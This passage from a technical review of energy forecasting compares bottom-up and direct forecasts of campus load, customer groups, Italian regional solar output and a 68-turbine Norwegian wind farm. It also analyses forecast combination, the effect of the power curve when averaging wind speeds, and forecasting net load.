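Feng and Zhang got the lowest error by summing random forest forecasts for the buildings. This error was about a fifth lower than the 1.05 they got by forecasting the campus directly with the same kind of model. Using the hierarchy improved all ten models, whether by bottom-up, least squares reconciliation or MinT. Reconciliation beat bottom-up only for the support vector models.

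The third row shows the result of adding component data to a model of the total, as Hendry and Hubrich suggested. This helped, but less than summing the component forecasts did, probably because a single campus model has to learn 13 routines from one series. The buildings also had little in common, which favours bottom-up. They included a library with a steady load, lecture and laboratory buildings, four residence halls and a parking structure with solar panels.

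Combining the ten campus forecasts mainly protected against picking a bad model. A plain average had an error of 1.38, slightly lower than that of the typical single model. The best combination, which used linear regression to set the weights, had an error of 1.10, still higher than that of the random forest alone.

The figure of 0.83 probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. It is the best of 30 results, from ten models and three ways of using the hierarchy, and Feng and Zhang selected it using the test data. They also assigned days to the training and test sets at random within each month, so a test day often had training days on either side. Forecasting a year that was not in the training data would be harder. However, the bottom-up random forest beat the best models from the other groups in every month, on every day of the week and at every hour, so its lead didn't depend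 on a few unusual days.

### Grouping customers

A utility with hundreds of thousands of customers can also forecast at a level between the single meter and the total. Sevlian and Rajagopal cite work by Quilumba and colleagues, who found that clustering customers with similar consumption could improve the forecast. The aim is to make each group large enough to have a visible pattern without mixing customers whose patterns differ.

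Pourkeramati, Wadge and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Paradigms in the Energy Sector*, tried clustering on about 300 British meters but chose to group them by contract, sector (such as schools or offices) and district, because these groups were easier to explain. Grouping by contract didn't significantly improve accuracy, grouping by sector did relatively badly, and grouping by district did slightly better than the others. But they used weather data only for the district forecasts, so the advantage may have come from that data instead of the grouping.

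They also warn, citing a 2023 study, that errors can build up in a sum of many small forecasts and that bottom-up may not give the best total. They describe forecasting the whole portfolio directly as an alternative but give no figures comparing the two.

### Solar power by site, zone and country

Forecasters often cannot predict solar power bottom-up from individual sites. Pierro, Cornaro and colleagues (2020) explain in *Regional solar power forecasting*, a report for the International Energy Agency, that this requires detailed knowledge of every plant in the area. Many small rooftop systems have no meter that the grid operator can read, and data protection law can hide their location and size. Even the national total may be an estimate. Italy's grid operator, Terna, for example, publishes hourly solar output without measuring all of it.

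Forecasters therefore usually predict a sample of sites and scale up the result, or treat a whole region as one "virtual" power plant and predict its output from the weather. The 2020 report tests only methods of the second kind, so it doesn't show whether summing site forecasts would have been better.

Several of the same researchers later compared forecasting the parts with forecasting the total at a coarser level. In *Progress in regional PV power forecasting*, Pierro, Gentili and colleagues (2022) forecast Italy's solar output a day ahead in two ways. The first method forecast each of the country's six electricity market zones and merged the results, weighted by capacity. The second made a single forecast for the whole country. Both used the same weather model and the same kind of neural network.

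The zone forecasts had a root mean squared error of 2.22 percent of installed capacity, compared with 2.34 percent for the national forecast. With 19.7 gigawatts of panels, those errors are about 437 and 461 megawatts. Pierro and colleagues prefer the national forecast because it is much simpler and nearly as accurate. They also cite an earlier study of a smaller area, in which the single regional forecast was slightly better than the merged cluster forecasts. The two methods look roughly tied, since the gaps are small and go in both directions.

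The zone results also show that solar errors partly cancel across a country. The zones' errors ranged from 3.3 to 4.6 percent of capacity. Weighted by capacity, these would give a national error of about 3.9 percent if the zones' errors were perfectly correlated, and about 1.9 percent if they were independent. The actual national error was 2.22 percent, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.1. A weather system that causes forecast errors in Milan may not affect Sicily. Sites close together share much more of their weather, which is why assuming independence worked so badly for the 751 American sites that Moradi and colleagues studied.

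The 2020 report found a similar fall with another method, from an average of 5.5 percent in the zones to 3.6 percent for Italy. Its authors fitted two curves to the fall in error with area $A$:

$$
a\Big(1+\frac{b}{\sqrt{A}}\Big)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
a\,e^{-b\sqrt{A}} .
$$

The first levels off at $a$ and the second falls towards zero. Both fitted the data well, so Italy isn't large enough to show whether solar errors have a floor like the one for load.

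Both studies describe the lower national error as a benefit of stronger transmission lines between the zones, since the operator could then manage the country as one area. That is right for the national total, but merging the zones doesn't improve the forecast for Sicily, which the operator still needs when the lines into Sicily are nearly full.

### Combining forecasts that share a weather model

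The 2020 report also combined six forecasts of Italy's total solar output. Five used the same weather forecasts, and the sixth repeated the previous day's output. The table gives root mean squared errors as a percentage of capacity.

| Forecast of the national total | Error |
|---|---|
| Best single method | 3.67 |
| Plain average of the best two | 3.46 |
| Weighted average, with 30 weights that depend on the weather | 3.45 |
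| Neural network that combines all six | 3.41 |

The plain average of two forecasts gave most of the available gain, and using 30 fitted weights added almost nothing. Including the weaker forecasts in the average made it worse.

The report gives a rule for choosing what to average. For two forecasts, let $r$ be the worse one's error divided by the better one's, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. Averaging them beats the better forecast if

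$$
r^2 + 2\rho r < 3 .
$$

In the report, the correlations between pairs of forecasts ranged from 0.54 to 0.81. With a correlation of 0.8, the second forecast helps if its error is at most about 11 percent larger than the first's. With a correlation of 0.54, the limit is about 27 percent.

Sharing a weather model raises these correlations, so weather errors can remain after forecasts are combined for the same reason that they remain after summing. The 2020 report cites several examples. In one, averaging forecasts for a single solar plant reduced the error by 6 percent with two weather models, but by only 3 percent when all the forecasts used the same one. In another, combining five methods with the same weather input reduced the root mean squared error for 32 plants by an average of 0.6 percent. A blend of four weather models reduced the mean absolute error of sunshine forecasts by 15 percent.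 An operator forecasting solar output may therefore gain more from adding a second weather model than from adding a second method of converting the same weather forecast into power.

### Averaging wind speeds or averaging power

Weather models produce forecasts on a grid of cells, and a wind farm or a region usually covers several cells. The forecaster can average the weather across those cells and convert the average to power, or convert each cell's weather to power and then average the results.

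The order would make no difference if power were proportional to the weather variable. Solar output is fairly close to proportional to sunlight, and averaging the sunlight first seems to do little harm over large areas. When Pierro and colleagues varied the number of inputs in 2022, the best forecast for Sardinia used all 109 grid points separately, while the best for northern Italy merged its 382 points into six clusters. For the whole country, the average of all 1,325 points was enough. (Their comparison of zonal and national forecasts lists 20 clusters as best for the country, so the two choices probably performed similarly.) Panels are spread across the country, and too many similar inputs made the neural network hard to train. With more than about 60 inputs for Italy, the network did worse than a simple method that looks up past days with similar weather.

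Wind power is different because a turbine's power typically rises with the cube of the wind speed, as Yakoub, Mathew and Leal (2023) note in *Direct and indirect short-term aggregated turbine- and farm-level wind power forecasts*. Suppose the forecast speeds at two turbines are 5 and 11 metres per second. Their average is 8, which gives 512 when cubed, in arbitrary units of power. Cubing each speed first gives 125 and 1,331, which average 728. Averaging the speeds first therefore gives a forecast 30 percent too low.

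For a cubic curve and speeds spread evenly around their mean $m$ with standard deviation $s$, the average power is

$$
m^3 + 3ms^2 .
$$

With a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, this is 512 + 216 = 728. A forecaster who averages first omits the second term, which grows with the square of the standard deviation.

Averaging the wind speeds first can also make the forecast too high, because a real turbine stops gaining power above some speed. Suppose each turbine reaches its maximum at 12 metres per second and holds it at higher speeds. If two turbines have wind speeds of 9 and 15, the average speed is 12, so the forecast is the maximum, 1,728. The turbines would produce 729 and 1,728, an average of about 1,229.

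These are two turbines with different winds, so averaging the power is always right. If two forecasters predict 5 and 11 for the same turbine, only one speed will occur, and the right order depends on why the forecasts differ. If one of them is right and the operator can't tell which, the expected power is again 728. But suppose the true speed is 8 and each forecast misses it by an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. Converting each forecast to power first then gives 728 on average, when the turbine will produce 512. Averaging the speeds first gives about 620, because it halves the variance of the error before the curve magnifies it.

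*Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) gives another reason why a wind farm's output isn't a simple sum. It describes the common practice of putting the wind speed forecast through the manufacturer's power curve for each turbine and adding up the results. This ignores wakes, the slower air behind each turbine. If a wake slows the wind by 10 percent, a turbine whose power varies with the cube of wind speed loses about 27 percent of its power. Wake models correct for this using the farm's layout and the wind direction. The correction differs from turbine to turbine, so it has to be made before summing.

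### A wind farm with 68 turbines

Yakoub and colleagues compared the sum of forecasts for individual turbines with forecasts for the whole wind farm at Smøla in Norway, which has 68 turbines and a capacity of 150 megawatts. They used four years of hourly data and weather forecasts from three models, IFS, Euro4 and MEPS. The table gives root mean squared errors in megawatts for models that predict power directly from weather forecasts.

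| Weather input | Sum of turbine forecasts | Forecast of the farm |
|---|---|---|
| IFS, 7.6 km grid | 13.12 | 14.82 |
| Euro4, 3 km grid | 13.89 | 15.70 |
| MEPS, 2.5 km grid | 15.04 | 17.51 |
| One power forecast per weather model, then combined | 12.08 | 14.10 |
| All three weather models as inputs to one power model | 11.76 | 13.29 |

The summed turbine forecasts were better in every row, by 11 to 14 percent. The weather model with the coarsest grid did best, although MEPS was also at a disadvantage because its winds were for 10 metres above the ground instead of turbine height. Using all three weather models reduced the error by about a tenth compared with using only the best one, and giving all three to one power model as inputs worked slightly better than combining three power forecasts. In Feng and Zhang's campus results, extra inputs also did better than merged models.

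Yakoub and colleagues attribute the advantage of summing turbine forecasts to turbine errors that cancel. But unpredictable variations in the turbines' output also cancel in the farm's actual output, so the advantage must come from the models. Each turbine model used the four nearest grid cells and that turbine's own history, and summing 68 separately fitted models probably averaged out some of their fitting errors. Turbine models also work better when some turbines are shut down.

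Averaging wind speeds before applying the power curve explains only part of the gap. In a second set of forecasts, Yakoub and colleagues first predicted wind speed and then converted it to power. For the whole-farm forecast, they used the average speed over all turbines and fitted a curve from that average to the farm's output. The average speed was easier to predict than the speed at a single turbine, with an error of 1.20 metres per second against 1.30. Yet the whole-farm power forecast was worse, with an error of 13.48 megawatts against 11.90 for the sum of the turbine forecasts.

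Even with measured speeds, the farm's fitted curve had an error of 4.15 megawatts. If that error was independent of the error in the predicted speed, removing it would have lowered the forecast error from 13.48 to about 12.8 megawatts, closing less than half of the gap. The farm forecasts that never averaged wind speeds were worse by almost as much. A fitted curve can correct for most of the loss in the example of 512 and 728 if the spread of speeds across the farm is similar from day to day.

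The study covers one farm. The archived weather forecasts were also never more than about six hours old, so errors for the day-ahead market would be larger.

### Correcting the weather or the power

A forecaster can correct systematic errors in the weather forecast, in the power forecast or in both. The two-step method at Smøla corrects the weather forecast by fitting the predicted wind speeds to those measured at the turbines. This reduced the error in the farm's average wind speed by 9 percent for IFS, 5 percent for Euro4 and 19 percent for MEPS, but the power forecasts hardly benefited. With all three weather models, the root mean squared error for the farm was 13.48 megawatts with the two-step method and 13.29 with the one-step method.

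The likely reason is that the one-step model also corrects errors in the weather forecast, without producing a corrected wind speed. If IFS usually forecasts westerly winds that are too strong, a model fitted to actual power will learn to predict less power from them. The exception was MEPS, whose wind speeds needed the most correction. With MEPS, the two-step method reduced the mean absolute error from 11.84 to 10.70 megawatts, although the root mean squared error barely changed.

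For solar power, the results depend on whether the forecast is for one plant or a region. In the 2022 study, Pierro and colleagues replaced one weather model with another that was about 50 percent more accurate, and the error in the zones' power forecasts fell by only about 20 percent. They estimate that the same change would reduce the error for a single plant by at least 40 percent. A better method of converting weather forecasts into regional power forecasts reduced the error by up to 30 percent. They suggest that some methods may have performed best because they rescaled their power forecasts using recent output. At regional level, rescaling can also correct for problems unrelated to the weather, such as panels out of service or an outdated figure for installed capacity.

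Neither study tested each correction alone and both together on the same forecasts. On this evidence, correcting the weather forecast helps most when the raw forecast is poor or the power model can't learn from past output.

### Load minus solar output

Rooftop panels often sit behind the customer's meter, so the meter records only net load, which is consumption minus local generation. The parking structure in Feng and Zhang's data sometimes had a negative net load during the day. An operator can forecast net load as a single series, or forecast consumption and solar output separately and subtract.

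Subtracting reverses the effect of correlation. If the load error has standard deviation $\sigma_L$, the solar error has $\sigma_S$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the net error is

$$
\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_S^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_L\sigma_S .
$$

Suppose the errors in the demand and solar forecasts have standard deviations of 30 and 40 megawatts. The error in the forecast of net demand, which is demand minus solar output, then has a standard deviation of 50 megawatts if the two errors are independent, 36 if their correlation is 0.5 and 61 if it is −0.5. An unexpectedly hot, clear afternoon raises both air conditioning use and solar output, so the errors partly cancel. Unexpected cloud on a cool day lowers solar output and raises demand for lighting, so the errors add up.

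Forecasting solar output and consumption separately has an advantage when the number of panels is growing. The forecaster can predict output per megawatt of panels and multiply by current capacity, as both Italian studies do in effect. A model of net load has to infer the growth from a series that also reflects changes in consumption. But separate forecasts require data on solar output, which are often unavailable for panels behind the meter.

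Net load is also hard to forecast top-down, because consumption and solar output can nearly cancel. The proportions used to divide a total close to zero can be very large or negative.

### Where combining came before summing

The 2025 study of British meters comes closest to combining forecasts at each node before summing them. Pourkeramati and colleagues fitted three models to every meter, combined them with weights based on recent errors, and summed the forecasts by sector, district and portfolio. Their formula has one weight per model and doesn't show the weights varying by meter. If they did use the same weights for every meter, combining after summing would have given the same total, but it might not have if they recalculated the weights at each meter.

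Feng and Zhang merged ten forecasts of the campus total, and the 2020 solar report merged six forecasts of the national total, so neither combined forecasts at the component level. When the 2022 solar study added up the zones, it used a single method in each zone. At Smøla, Yakoub and colleagues weighted the power forecasts by their errors over the previous six hours. It is unclear from their account whether they did this for each turbine or after summing. With three weather models, weighting by turbine would need 136 free weights and weighting after summing would need only two. Six hours of errors is very little data for estimating either set.

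None of these studies tried both orders on the same forecasts. Feng and Zhang had enough forecasts to do so, because their bottom-up tests produced ten for each of 13 buildings. They could have combined the ten forecasts for each building and then summed the 13 results, or summed each model's 13 forecasts and then combined the ten totals.

Sevlian and Rajagopal's curves suggest what such a test might find. For a single home, their two time series models are almost tied, and weighting them in inverse proportion to squared error would give the simpler model a weight of 0.51. For a load of 100 megawatts, its weight would be only 0.24, because the fuller model's error levels off much lower. Sevlian and Rajagopal suggest that most methods are "merely overfitting random noise" when they forecast very small groups. Weights set home by home would not reflect the clear difference between the models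 at the total. The calculation is rough, since it ignores the correlation between the two models' errors and uses models fitted to each group's total. Still, it suggests that combining at single meters is a poor way to identify the best model for the grid.
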